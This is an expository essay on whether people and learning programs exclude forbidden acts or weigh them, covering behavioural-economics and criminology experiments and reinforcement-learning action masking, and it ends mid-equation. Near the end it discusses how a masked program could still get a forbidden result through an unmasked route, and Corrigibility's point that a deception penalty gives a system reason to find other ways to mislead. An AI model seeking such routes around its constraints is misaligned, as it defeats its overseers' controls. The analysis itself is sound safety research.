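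Almost all of the 43 expected to resist. Toussaert asked each subject to guess what another person with the same ranking would do, and paid for correct guesses. One of the 43 guessed that the other person would read the story. Of the 27 who had to decide during the task, one read it, compared with a quarter of the other subjects who faced the same choice. This is good evidence that the 43 wanted to avoid the effort of resisting, and were not simply afraid of giving in.

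The evidence that resisting the story burdened them is weaker. Of those with no access to the story, 52 per cent answered all five prompts correctly, compared with 32 per cent of those who could choose whether to read it. But people who ranked no access first tended to do better at the task anyway. Once Toussaert allowed for this, the gap was only marginally significant, and the experiment was too small to detect modest differences reliably.

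The same experiment also found people of the other kinds. A third of the subjects initially ranked the freedom to decide above both other menus, as Kreps's model allows, though that share halved when they had to pay for it. When subjects were classified by what they would pay, the largest group, at 30 per cent, behaved as the standard rule predicts for people who don't want to read the story. They would pay to avoid guaranteed access, but nothing to remove the choice. These proportions shouldn't be applied to the accountant, because nobody in the laboratory had a duty not to read the story and reading it cost $2 at most.

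People are often unwilling to pay much for a restriction. Toussaert cites an experiment by Ned Augenblick and colleagues in which 59 per cent of subjects wanted to bind themselves when it was free, but almost nobody did when it cost 25 cents. That could mean that the temptations were weak, or that some people who accept a free restriction barely care about it. A refusal to pay 25 cents shows at most that the untaken option makes the person worse off by less than that amount.

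Where people do find it an effort to resist temptation, that effort affects how to judge a policy. Toussaert's example is a ban on smoking in public places. If a former smoker who never relapses has to resist every time someone lights up beside her, the ban saves her that effort. An economist who counts only cigarettes would miss this benefit. A higher tax on cigarettes wouldn't save her the effort, because she isn't buying any.

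People also avoid choices for reasons other than temptation. Economists study generosity with the dictator game, in which one person receives money and decides how much to give to a stranger. In 2006 Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes gave people $10 to divide, then offered them $9 to leave without the stranger ever learning of the game. They could have kept all $10 by playing, so under the standard rule the game was worth at least $10 to anyone who likes money. Yet 11 of 40 people took the $9. In a second study 9 of 21 did so, but only 1 of 24 when the stranger would not have known where any money came from. Most of those who left apparently wanted to avoid disappointing the stranger, since they gave up a dollar and the stranger got nothing.

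Edward Lazear, Ulrike Malmendier and Roberto Weber (2012) showed that this matters for measuring generosity. They let people choose between playing a dictator game and staying out of it, and fewer people shared when they could stay out. When playing paid more than staying out, more people entered, but mainly those who shared least. A dictator game with no exit therefore mixes people who like sharing with people who share but would rather not have been asked, and their gifts can be identical, like the refusals of the tempted and untempted accountants.

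### Declining as part of the outcome

Sen offers a different explanation of why the rest of the menu can matter. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, he distinguishes a culmination outcome, which is what a person ends up with, from a comprehensive outcome, which also includes how it came about. His example is a guest at a garden party who can see which chair is the most comfortable. She would be delighted if the host led her to it, but if she has to choose for herself, she takes a worse one because she doesn't want to be the person who rushed for the best seat.

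Suppose a guest values the best chair at 5 and an ordinary one at 3, but taking the best chair herself would embarrass her enough to lower its value by 4. If the host seats her in the best chair, she gets 5. If she chooses for herself, the best chair is worth only 5 − 4 = 1, so she takes an ordinary one. An observer who recorded only where she sat would then conclude that she prefers ordinary chairs.

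The accountant's aversion may be to copying the list herself, which she ranks below abstaining, rather than to having a copy. If a fault in the office software sent her one, she might delete it without feeling that anything bad had happened to her. Assigning a value of −10 to "the accountant has a copy" would misplace the aversion and wrongly imply that she should pay to prevent the fault.

The value of an outcome can depend on what someone declined as well as on who chose. A person who is fasting and a person who is starving may both go without food for a day, but only the first could have eaten. If someone locks the kitchen, the first person eats exactly as much as before, but she can no longer fast, and her hunger loses its point because she has no meal to decline.

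The accountant might similarly value being trusted with the list and leaving it alone. If this is worth 2 to her, and she feels no temptation, her menu is worth 2 with the list out and 0 with it locked away. She would pay up to £2 to keep open an option she is certain she will never take. Kreps's model can't explain this payment by uncertainty, because she has none. If she also had to resist a temptation of 6, leaving the cupboard open would make her 4 worse off overall, and the manager would learn only that total from her answer.

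As with the slices of cake, describing the options more fully would restore the standard rule. "Leaving a list she could have copied" would be worth 2 and "leaving a list locked in a cupboard" would be worth 0, but only because each description now includes part of the menu.

### Actions that other people expect

An action the accountant doesn't take can also affect her through what other people do. A simple game, loosely based on one Sen discusses about passing fruit, shows how. A bowl with one mango and one apple reaches the accountant, then her colleague. She can take a fruit, or pass the bowl on and have whatever he leaves. The mango is worth 10 to her if he leaves it for her, but only 7 if she takes it herself, because she dislikes grabbing. The apple is worth 2.

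If her colleague would take the mango, passing the bowl gets her the apple, so she takes the mango herself, for a value of 7. If she knows that he never takes the last mango, passing gets her the mango with a value of 10, so she passes. He ends up with the apple in both cases, so no one could tell from a record of who ate what that his rule had changed her choice.

It also matters whether he excludes the mango or is indifferent between the fruits. If he is indifferent and picks at random, passing is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, which is less than 7, so she takes the mango. She passes only if the chance that he will leave it is greater than 5/8. A colleague who is averse to taking the mango would affect her choice in the same way as one who excludes it, provided she is equally sure that he will leave it.

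Threats work through expectations too. Suppose the firm is thinking of cutting the accountant's pay by £5. She threatens that if it does, she will copy the list and hand it to a competitor, which would leave the firm £50 worse off overall. If the firm believes her, it leaves her pay alone and she never copies the list.

Game theorists call a set of plans a Nash equilibrium if nobody could do better by changing only their own plan. The accountant's threat and the firm's restraint are a Nash equilibrium even when she is averse to copying. The firm can't gain by cutting her pay if she would copy the list in response, and she can't gain by dropping the threat while the firm leaves her pay alone. But if the firm did cut her pay, leaving the list would give her −5 and copying it −15, so she would not carry out the threat. In the 1960s Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter standard, now called subgame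 perfection, which requires each plan to be best at every point in the game, including points that the players never reach. The averse accountant's threat doesn't meet this standard. A firm that knows her values will cut her pay, and it will do the same to an accountant who excludes copying.

If the firm cuts the indifferent accountant's pay, she gets −5 whether she copies the list or leaves it alone. Both replies are equally good for her, so two outcomes pass Selten's test. In one, she would copy the list after a cut, so the firm doesn't cut her pay. In the other, she would leave the list alone, so the firm cuts it. An accountant's values alone make her threat credible only if a cut would make her angry enough to prefer copying. An unused threat makes no difference if the firm hasn't heard of it or never wanted to cut her pay.

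If the firm is unsure, it has to estimate the chance q that she would copy the list. Cutting her pay is worth 5(1 − q) − 50q to the firm, which is positive when q is below 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Under the logit rule with noise of 2, the averse accountant copies the list 0.7 per cent of the time and the indifferent one 50 per cent. The firm would therefore cut only the averse accountant's pay, so her aversion costs her £5.

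The same aversion can also lead the firm to trust her. Suppose letting an accountant work on the list unsupervised saves the firm £5 if she doesn't copy it and costs £50 if she does. The firm gains on average only if the probability that she copies it is below 1/11, the same threshold as before. It will therefore leave the averse accountant alone with the list and pay someone to watch the indifferent one.

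## Whether people exclude forbidden acts or weigh them

A firm that trusts the accountant with the client list cannot be sure that she would still refuse to copy it if a competitor offered her more. A large enough offer will change her decision if she weighs copying against the reward, but not if she excludes copying as an option. To find out whether people exclude or weigh forbidden acts, criminologists have used surveys about theft and violence, and economists have run experiments in which people can earn money by lying.

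### Payment and punishment

Suppose that an employee who weighs copying attaches a penalty of c pounds to it. She copies the list when the payment t, minus the expected cost of punishment s, is greater than c:

t − s > c.

For example, a 10 per cent chance of losing £50 makes s equal to £5. Everyone who weighs copying in this way has a compensation price of c + s.

At a hypothetical "weighing firm", everyone weighs copying, and their penalties are spread evenly from £0 to £100. At a hypothetical "mixed firm", 70 per cent of employees exclude copying, and the penalties of the other 30 per cent are spread evenly from £0 to £20.

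| Payment for copying | Expected punishment | Copy at the weighing firm | Copy at the mixed firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | £0 | 10% | 15% |
| £10 | £5 | 5% | 7.5% |
| £60 | £0 | 60% | 30% |
| £60 | £5 | 55% | 30% |
| £200 | £0 | 100% | 30% |

When the payment is £10, the threat of punishment deters people at both firms. When it is £60, the threat still deters 5 per cent of employees at the weighing firm, because their penalties lie between £55 and £60. It deters nobody at the mixed firm, where 30 per cent would copy for much less and the rest wouldn't copy for any payment.

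The last column would look the same if the 70 per cent attached a penalty of £10,000 to copying instead of excluding it, as long as no offer came near £10,000. Researchers therefore can't tell exclusion from a very large penalty by counting the people who copy. They need other evidence, such as what people notice or how long they take to refuse.

### The moral filter

Exclusion is central to Situational Action Theory, which the criminologist Per-Olof Wikström began to develop in the late 1990s. The Centre for Analytic Criminology's *Situational Action Theory* explains that the theory treats crimes as actions that break moral rules stated in law. When a person is tempted or provoked, her own morals, applied to the moral norms of the setting, determine which responses she sees as open to her. Wikström calls this step the moral filter. If the filter removes a crime, she will not commit it, but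 she has not chosen to obey the law, because she never saw the crime as an option.

If the crime gets through the filter, she may commit it out of habit, without considering anything else, or she may deliberate. What Wikström calls controls affect the outcome only when she deliberates under conflicting rules. Self-control matters mainly when her own morals oppose the crime and the setting encourages it, while deterrence matters mainly when her morals permit the crime and the setting opposes it. Wikström calls this the principle of the conditional relevance of controls.

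Suppose a competitor offers to buy a firm's client list. An accountant who thinks copying the list is wrong, at a firm where everyone agrees with her, does not think of it as something she might do. If her colleagues all sell lists, she may start to see it as a possibility, and her self-control then affects whether she does it. If she sees nothing wrong with it but the firm forbids it, her decision depends largely on the risk of getting caught. An accountant who has sold lists for years at a firm that doesn't mind may do it again without deliberating. Like the first accountant, she ignores the threat of punishment, so insensitivity to punishment doesn't by itself show that someone excludes a crime from consideration.

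Wikström's filter is closer to a limit on attention than to a rule like the excluding accountant's. With either one, a person would behave the same if payments rose or punishments got heavier.

### What people consider

One way to test the filter is to ask people what they considered doing as well as what they did. In *When Crime is not an Option*, Brauer and Tittle (2017) used face-to-face interviews with 573 adults in the Dhaka District of Bangladesh. They measured personal morality by people's moral beliefs, moral identity, empathy and guilt at contemplating violence. People with higher scores and people with more exposure to strong moral settings were less likely to contemplate an aggressive response to a provocation. Contemplating aggression was associated with violent acts.

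This fits the idea of a filter, but the measures overlap. Someone who feels guilty about contemplating violence has an obvious reason to avoid contemplating it, or at least to avoid admitting it to an interviewer. The theory also predicts that a person's morals and her setting interact, each changing the effect of the other, but Brauer and Tittle found separate effects of each. In their review of 37 studies, *What next for tests of the situational model of Situational Action Theory?*, Hardie and Rose (2025) therefore count the Dhaka survey as giving no support to this interaction.

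*An experimental test of Situational Action Theory of crime causation* (Sattler, van Veen and colleagues, 2022) reports a German experiment that changed the circumstances instead of relying on differences between the places people live. The researchers asked 3,088 people to imagine a chance to sell prescription drugs illegally. They used two versions of each of four factors: the possible gain, the sanctions, the risk of detection, and other people's moral attitudes. This gave 16 stories, with an average of 193 readers each. The researchers also measured participants' morality and self-control.

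They analysed the answers with a double-hurdle model, which, like the hurdle model of spending, has separate equations, here for whether someone considers an action and how willing she is to take it. Personal morality affected whether people saw selling the drugs as an option. Deterrence, self-control and the attitudes of others affected how willing they were to do it. This is roughly what we would expect if people exclude forbidden acts, since morality would affect who weighs the crime at all and punishment would affect how they weigh it. But in Wikström's theory the attitudes of others should also affect what people see as an option, and the experiment found no such effect.

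The researchers assigned the stories, so the effect of deterrence can't be due to cautious people happening to live where the police are strict. But they could not assign people their morals, and people gave up no real money by refusing an imaginary offer. Someone who briefly considered the money might still prefer to say that she would never dream of selling the drugs.

In *Peeking into the Black Box of Offender Decision-Making*, Herrmann, Uhl and Treiber looked for signs of deliberation that are harder to fake. They showed video scenarios to 595 adults in Britain and recorded how people reached their decisions. Personal morality and the perceived morality of the setting predicted who did not see the crime as an option, who deliberated about it, and who saw it as the only option. People who said they had deliberated took longer, found the decision harder and felt less confident. These measures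 make it less likely that people invented their reports afterwards. But someone who weighs the crime and assigns it a very large penalty might also refuse quickly, because the comparison is so easy.

They found that self-control predicted less willingness to commit the crime among people who had deliberated about deterrents, but not among those who felt a moral conflict. This fits poorly with the theory, because Wikström's principle predicts that self-control matters most when people feel a moral conflict.

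### Whether deterrence works only on some people

Many other studies have tested whether self-control and deterrence matter only when the moral filter is weak. *Deterrence Perceptions, Self-Control Ability and the Moral Filter* (Hirtenlehner and Leitgöb, 2024), one of the more detailed, analyses a survey of adolescent shoplifting. Young people who thought they would probably get caught stole less, and this association was stronger among those with poor self-control, but mainly when the moral filter was weak. Hirtenlehner and Leitgöb conclude that deterrence plays a secondary role, because the threat of getting caught can only influence people who are considering theft.

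Hardie and Rose review studies published between 2016 and 2020, which together tested 51 interactions. They judge that 35 of these (69 per cent) fully supported the theory. Support was strongest for the general claim that criminogenic settings have more effect on people prone to crime, which held in 13 of 15 tests. It was weaker for the claims that bear most directly on exclusion.

| Interaction | Tests | Full support | Partial | None |
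|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proneness to crime and setting | 15 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Morality and self-control | 14 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Morality and deterrence | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Others | 14 | 11 | 1 | 2 |

Even full support doesn't show that people with strong morals exclude crime. Suppose everyone weighs copying the list, using the logit rule with noise of 2, and copying gains them £5. One employee has a penalty of 2 and another a penalty of 15. The firm then introduces a punishment with an expected cost of £4.

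| Employee | Chance of copying before | Chance of copying after | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 2 | 81.8% | 37.8% | 44 |
| Penalty of 15 | 0.67% | 0.09% | 0.6 |

Both employees weigh the punishment in the same way, and it divides each one's odds of copying by about 7.4. It seems to affect only the employee with weak scruples because the one with strong scruples was already so unlikely to copy that her chance could not fall much further. An interaction between morality and deterrence would therefore appear in an analysis of percentage points but not in an analysis of the odds.

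Hardie and Rose found that the choice of method made a large difference in the published research. Of the 39 interactions that researchers tested with linear methods, or by analysing the size of the effect at different levels, 33 fully supported the theory, compared with only 2 of the other 12. Hardie and Rose suspect that some non-linear methods miss real interactions, and recommend applying several methods to the same data. They may be right about those methods, but the 33 supportive results are much weaker evidence for exclusion than they look, because a population that only ever weighs crimes can also produce an interaction in percentage points.

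The measures are a further problem. Most of the studies asked people about their past offences and, separately, about their general attitudes, so they could not show what people were thinking when they had the chance to steal. Only 9 of the 51 tests used data about particular situations. The theory defines self-control as keeping to one's own morals under pressure, but most questionnaires measure general impulsiveness. Herman and Pogarsky (2024), in *Moral salience situational moral evaluations and criminal choice*, similarly object that researchers often measure morality by asking how wrong it is to take something that belongs to someone else, without mentioning any circumstances. An accountant might call that very wrong and still see nothing wrong with taking a copy of a list she compiled herself.

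Some results contradict the theory more directly. De Buck and Pauwels (2022), in *Moral Correspondence, Moral Conflict, and Minor Rule-Breaking*, showed 3,591 people a pictured opportunity to commit a minor theft. Self-control and perceived deterrence had especially strong effects on people with weak morals in a setting that encouraged theft. According to Wikström, such people have no conflict to resolve, so controls should matter less. The result makes more sense if these people were weighing whether to steal and were the most likely to do it.

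There are also exceptions by place and by type of offence. A study in Russia and Ukraine found that a neighbourhood's moral climate had more influence on people less prone to crime, the opposite of the prediction. In *Morality–Environment Interactions and Youth Crime*, Xun, Roman and colleagues followed 716 adolescents in Britain and 588 in China over three annual surveys. In Britain, the combination of weak moral rules and exposure to settings that encourage crime predicted more offending than their separate effects would suggest. In China, even the separate effects were weaker and less consistent.

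Hardie and Rose note that studies of digital piracy and cyberbullying, acts that many people regard as normal, tended to find no interaction or the reverse of the predicted one. They suggest that people with weak morals do these things without deliberating, so only people with stronger morals have anything to control. That is possible, but if deterrence can matter more to people with weak morals in one study and to people with strong morals in another, researchers have to specify in advance which offences belong in which group.

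### Lying for money

Experiments on lying avoid some of these problems, because the researcher sets and pays the reward for lying. In 2005 the economist Uri Gneezy had people tell a partner, truthfully or not, which of two divisions of money would give the partner more. When a successful lie earned the sender $1 and cost the partner $1, 36 per cent of senders lied. When the partner's loss was $10 instead, 17 per cent lied. When the gain and the loss were both $10, 52 per cent lied. Gneezy concluded that people weigh the harm of a lie against its rewards.

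Hurkens and Kartik (2008), in *Would I lie to you?*, showed that Gneezy's data also fit the simpler hypothesis that some people never lie and the rest lie whenever they prefer the result. Gneezy had given other people a direct choice between the same divisions, with no need to lie, and 66, 42 and 90 per cent took the selfish one. If half of people never lie, we would expect 33, 21 and 45 per cent to lie, which is close to what happened.

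On this hypothesis, half of the population excludes lying, or has an infinite penalty for it, and the other half is indifferent to it. Because nobody has a finite aversion to lying, the size of the gain affects whether someone wants the result but never leads anyone to tell a lie she would otherwise have refused to tell. Hurkens and Kartik ran their own similar experiments and could not reject the hypothesis.

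Gibson, Tanner and Wagner (2013), in *Preferences for Truthfulness*, designed a test that could distinguish excluding a forbidden act from weighing it. Each of 261 students in Zurich played the chief executive of a company that had earned 31 cents a share when the market expected 35. Announcing 35 cents was legal within the experiment and paid 1.50 Swiss francs. Announcing the true figure paid one of five amounts between 0.30 and 1.50 francs, and each student made the choice at all five. A computer played the market, so no other participant could lose money.

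| What the truth cost, in francs | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who told the truth | 82.0% | 52.1% | 31.4% | 23.0% | 21.1% |

If there were only the two types, the same share of students should tell the truth at every positive cost. The fall from 82 to 52 per cent doesn't refute the hypothesis, because students who were indifferent to lying had no reason to lie when the truth cost nothing, and some may have started lying once it cost them money. The later fall is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. At a cost of 0.30 francs 136 students told the truth, and at 1.20 francs only 55 did, so at least 81 told the truth at the lower cost but lied at the higher one. Cost still had an effect when Gibson and colleagues left out the choices in which the truth was free.

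The 55 who still told the truth at 1.20 francs could fit either model, since they may have excluded lying or may have been willing to lie for two francs. Very few people changed their answers between 0.90 and 1.20 francs, which is consistent with a group who never lie, but the experiment didn't test amounts high enough to show this. The setting may also have encouraged weighing, since each student saw the five levels of pay together. A student who excludes harmful lies might have treated this one, which was legal and hurt nobody, as part of a game.

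A much larger body of evidence comes from experiments in which people roll a die in private and earn more for reporting a higher number. Researchers can't tell whether a particular person lied, but they can compare the reports with what fair dice would produce. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 studies that used private reports of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants. On average, people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If a die paid one dollar per spot, this would correspond to an average payment of about $4.10, compared with $3.50 if everyone were honest and $6 if everyone reported a six.

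Across these studies, the maximum gain from lying ranged from a few cents to $50, yet larger stakes barely changed the average report. If lying carried a fixed penalty, people whose penalty was worth $5 should have started lying when they could gain more than that. Hurkens and Kartik's two types, people who never lie and people who lie whenever they prefer the outcome, would explain the flat response. But they would not explain why some people lied only partially, for example by reporting a five after rolling a two, when a six would have paid more.

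Abeler and colleagues tested a range of explanations with new experiments and concluded that people mainly want to be honest and to be seen as honest. A person who claims the highest number may arouse suspicion, so a smaller lie can be worth more to her. Suspicion may also grow with the stakes and cancel out the extra temptation. In 2017 Agne Kajackaite and Gneezy compared the usual die game with one in which people thought of a number and then reported whether the die had matched it. No one could check what they had thought of. Higher stakes increased lying in this version but not in the usual one. This seems to be at least partly because people in the usual game weigh the risk of exposure.

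### Values people say they would never trade

Psychologists have also asked people directly whether they exclude certain trade-offs. In the 1990s Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca introduced the term "protected values" for values that people refuse to trade for any benefit, particularly money. In questionnaires, they asked people whether they would accept acts such as destroying natural forests if the benefits were large enough. Many said that no benefit would be enough. Some also said that a small amount of destruction was as bad as a large amount, as it would be if the penalty were infinite.

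In 2000 Baron and Sarah Leshner examined how seriously people meant such answers. They asked people who had called a value absolute to think of cases in which the benefits might justify violating it. Many could, and were then less likely to call the value absolute. People were also more willing to accept a violation if the harm was small or unlikely compared with the benefit. An accountant might say she would not copy a client list at any price, then agree that she would copy one to save a life, or would risk copying one by mistake to get her work done.

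These changes of mind are evidence against taking "never" literally, but they don't show that everyone who says it is weighing the act. The accountant may have a rule with exceptions she didn't mention, or a rule that applies only above a certain level of risk. Both of her answers were also easy to give, since no forest or client depends on them.

Gibson and colleagues connected stated values to paid choices. They scored each student's commitment to truthfulness as a protected value from 0 to 6, and students with higher scores told the truth more often. The cost of telling the truth also had less influence on them. In one version of the statistical model, the coefficient on cost was

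−6.10 + 0.75 × score,

with the model's other personal traits set at zero. It was therefore −6.10 for a student with a score of 0, and −6.10 + 4.50 = −1.60 for one with a score of 6. Students with the strongest stated commitment responded about a quarter as much to cost as those with none, but they still responded. If all of them had excluded lying, the coefficient for this group should have been zero. A mixture is still possible, in which some of them had excluded lying and others had only said so.

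### Separating exclusion from a very large penalty

Raising the payment can prove that someone has a price, but it can't prove that she has none. Response times could provide further evidence if researchers also varied the payment. Suppose an accountant weighs copying against the payment and her price is £10. She should take longer to refuse £9 than £1, because £9 is nearly enough. An accountant who excludes copying should refuse both equally fast. But if the first accountant's price were £10,000, both offers would be so far below it that the difference in her response times would be hard to detect.

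The economist Matthew Rabin suggested in 1995 that moral preferences and moral constraints give people different reasons to seek information. Gibson and colleagues cite his argument because they cannot distinguish preferences from constraints in their own experiment. Suppose a file is worth £2 to the accountant and has a 3 per cent chance of holding the confidential list. She can check its contents before deciding whether to copy it. If she checks, she copies it only when it is harmless, for an average gain of 0.97 × £2 = £1.94.

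| Accountant | Value without checking | Value with checking | What she would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of £10 | £1.70 | £1.94 | Up to 24p to check |
| Penalty of £10,000 | £0, because she leaves the file | £1.94 | Up to £1.94 to check |
| Excludes any file with a risk above 5% | £2 | £1.94 | Up to 6p to avoid checking |

The accountant who assigns an enormous penalty to forbidden acts is now the most eager to look. The accountant who excludes such acts would rather not know, because the file is currently permitted and checking can only rule it out. This test distinguishes the two accountants, which offers of money could not do.

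It works only if the excluding accountant tolerates some risk and, among permitted acts, cares only about what they are worth to her. If her rule forbids even a 3 per cent risk, checking could make the file permissible, and she would pay up to £1.94 for it, as would the accountant with the £10,000 penalty. If she dislikes copying a confidential list by accident, she may check even though her rule doesn't require it.

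People sometimes avoid learning whether their choice would hurt someone. In 2007 Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang offered people a choice between $6 and $5 for themselves. Taking the $6 might leave a stranger with $1 instead of $5, or it might leave the stranger better off, and they could find out which by clicking a button for free. Of 32 people, 14 did not click. Someone with a fixed dislike of hurting the stranger had reason to look, since the answer could only improve her choice. Those who did not look may have had a rule against knowingly taking money at someone else's expense. Or they may have cared little about the stranger but wanted to avoid feeling selfish, in which case they were still weighing that feeling against the money.

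## Whether excluding an action and penalising it produce different learning systems

An experimenter who watches someone refuse a bribe can't see whether the person excluded the act or gave it a very large penalty. With a computer program, the experimenter can build in one or the other and compare the results. In reinforcement learning, a program takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so that actions leading to higher total reward become more likely.

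### Masking and penalties

Suppose a program does the accountant's job. Each afternoon it can copy the confidential client list, work on the accounts, or stop for the day. It keeps a score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities, which start at 50, 30 and 20 per cent respectively.

Masking sets the probability of copying the list to zero, so the program never copies it. Masking also rescales the other probabilities to add up to 1, so working rises to 30/50, or 60 per cent, and stopping to 20/50, or 40 per cent.

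A penalty leaves copying available and takes something off the reward each time the program does it, so the program has to copy the list in order to learn not to. In the methods known as policy gradients, the score of the action just taken changes by

learning rate × reward × (1 − its probability),

and the score of every other action moves the opposite way, by learning rate × reward × its own probability. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a penalty of 10, the score for copying falls by 0.5, while the scores for working and stopping rise by 0.3 and 0.2.

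| | Copy | Work | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| With copying masked | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| After one penalty of 10 | 31.8% | 42.5% | 25.6% |

More penalties would bring the chance of copying close to zero without ever reaching it.

The mask also affects what the program learns. If the masked program works on the accounts and earns 1, the score for working rises by 0.04, the score for stopping falls by 0.04, and the score for copying does not change. If someone later removed the mask, nothing in the training would count against copying. The program would be like the excluding accountant after the clients publish their list, when she has only her original ranking to go by.

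### Harvesting with and without a mask

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2022) compared excluding invalid actions with penalising them in a simple strategy game. In games of up to 200 steps, a program earned 1 point when a worker harvested a resource and another when the worker brought it back to base. To give an order, the program first had to select the square of the unit it would command. Usually only two squares held a unit it could use, so 14 of the 16 squares were invalid on the smallest map and 574 of the 576 on the largest.

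Some programs trained with a mask over the invalid squares. Others trained without one and lost 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point for each invalid action. After 500,000 training steps, their average scores were as follows.

| Map | Mask | Penalty 0 | Penalty 0.01 | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 1 | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 30.3 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 25.9 |
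| 16 × 16 | 40 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 17.4 |

With penalties of 0.01 and 0.1, the programs had learned to avoid invalid squares almost entirely by the end of training, but on the three larger maps they had not learned to harvest. The penalty of 1 gave the worst results overall, and Huang and Ontañón suggest that it discouraged the programs from exploring. With no penalty, the program on the largest map selected an invalid square about 198 times per game.

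When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the program on the largest map selected an invalid square about 150 times per game. It had learned how to harvest but not which squares to avoid. It still scored far more than any program trained with penalties on that map.

The invalid actions in this game did nothing, so choosing them could not earn a program any reward. The experiment is good evidence that exclusion speeds up learning when most actions are useless. It doesn't test what happens when a forbidden action offers a gain, such as access to a client list that a competitor would pay for.

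### How avoidance spreads to permitted actions

Training without a mask can also make a program avoid actions that it should take. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a corridor that ends in a staircase. The action "descend" works only on the staircase. In the corridor it achieves nothing, while walking towards the staircase brings the program closer to a reward, so each update lowers the score for descending. Because the program uses the same parameters everywhere and has partly similar representations of the corridor and the staircase, these updates also lower the score for descending at the staircase, before the program has ever been there.

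Zabounidis and colleagues prove a limit on how likely the action can remain. If the program has n actions, all equally likely at first, then after T updates the probability of descending on the staircase is at most

e^(−K) / n,

where K is the sum of the small reductions that the T updates have passed on to the staircase. The proof requires that the invalid action is always worse than some valid one, and that the program's internal representation of the staircase overlaps with that of the places it has visited. With 43 actions, the probability starts at 1/43, or 2.3 per cent, and a K of about 5.5 is enough to push it below 0.01 per cent.

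In Craftax, a game with 43 actions and several dungeon floors, the probability of descending fell below 0.01 per cent within 50 million frames. It stayed below 1 per cent for more than 100 million frames, which kept the program off the deeper floors. It recovered only after the program had reached staircases often enough to learn what they were for. Programmers often add a bonus for varied choices, but in the conference version of the paper Zabounidis and colleagues note that this bonus has no direct effect in places the program hasn't visited.

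None of this required a special penalty for descending in the wrong place; a reward of zero was enough, because another action brought a higher reward. Giving an action a reward of zero therefore doesn't make a program indifferent to it, just as a value of 0 on an arbitrary scale doesn't make the accountant indifferent. Similarly, an office program that had handled hundreds of confidential lists might have almost stopped copying anything by the time it reached the staff holiday rota, which it was supposed to copy.

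Zabounidis and colleagues trained three kinds of network on Craftax.

| Network | No mask | Mask | Mask removed after training | Mask replaced by the program's own predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 26.9 | 30.4 | −0.9 | 28.6 |
| Recurrent | 36.7 | 38.3 | −0.9 | 36.4 |
| Hybrid | 43.9 | 45.6 | −0.9 | 43.2 |

The final difference between the first two columns is modest, so the suppression mostly slowed learning. In an easier version of the game, the hybrid network did slightly better without a mask (19.2 against 18.9). Losing the mask did much more damage than in the harvesting game, where the programs kept part of their skill.

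The last column comes from programs that trained with a mask and also learned to predict which actions were valid. Nothing in ordinary masked training required programs to distinguish the two kinds of situation, and their internal representations of them had a correlation of about 0.8 or more. Learning to predict validity reduced the correlation to about 0.4. These programs could then apply the rule themselves, without needing the mask at every step as the others did.

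### Buying off a penalty

A large enough later reward can also outweigh a penalty. If copying the list brings a program a penalty of 100 now and a reward of 150 later, the total is 50, and a program that maximises its total reward will copy it. Most programs discount later rewards, but at 1 per cent per step, the 150 is still worth more than 100 if it arrives within 40 steps. Raising the penalty to 1,000 only raises the reward needed to outweigh it. The harvesting programs with the largest penalty also learned the least.

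*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) adapts for machines the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's procedure for making ethical decisions under uncertainty, and tries it on an imaginary automated library. It lists forbidden states separately from utilities, because a larger positive utility can always outweigh a negative one. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in 2026 to guide the training of its Claude models, likewise treats hard constraints as "boundaries or filters on the space of acceptable actions" and not as weights.

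A masked program cannot copy the list, whatever the reward, but it can still earn the 150 through any permitted action that leads to the list being copied. If it can email the list to someone who will copy it, and the mask doesn't cover emails, it will learn to do that. In *Corrigibility*, a paper about AI systems that cooperate with attempts to correct them, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) similarly argue that a penalty for deception leaves a system with a reason to search for ways of misleading people that don't meet the definition of deception. They compare blocking particular routes to fitting a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread, and would prefer a design that doesn't create the incentive. Their objection also applies to masks, unless the mask covers every route.

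### Ranking forbidden actions below permitted ones

Another approach leaves the forbidden action available but trains the program to rank it last. Seurin, Preux and Pietquin (2019) developed this approach in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* for machines with a safety system that rejects dangerous commands. They used Q-learning, in which a program estimates the total future reward from each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate.

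A rejected command leaves the machine where it was, with no reward, so it can still take its best action at the next step. If two permitted actions are worth 1 and 0.5 and the program discounts future reward by 1 per cent per step, a forbidden action is worth 0.99. Ordinary Q-learning therefore ranks it just below the best permitted action and well above the other. Seurin and colleagues added a second training goal, called the frontier loss, which pushes the estimate for a forbidden action at least 0.1 below that of the worst permitted action, to 0.4 or less in this example.

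The tests used a maze where 3 of 15 actions worked in each room, and a text game with 46 commands. Ordinary Q-learning reached the maze's exit 20 per cent of the time and solved the text game half the time. With the frontier loss, the program tried fewer forbidden actions and learned both tasks more reliably.

The target ranking has the same form as the one that reproduces a fixed prohibition, with every permitted option above every forbidden one. But training balances it against the estimate of reward. Suppose that a forbidden action got past the safety system and was really worth 2. Seurin and colleagues gave the reward estimate a weight of 1 and the frontier loss a weight of 0.5. If each goal penalises the square of the error, the estimate q settles where

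(q − 2)² + 0.5(q − 0.4)²

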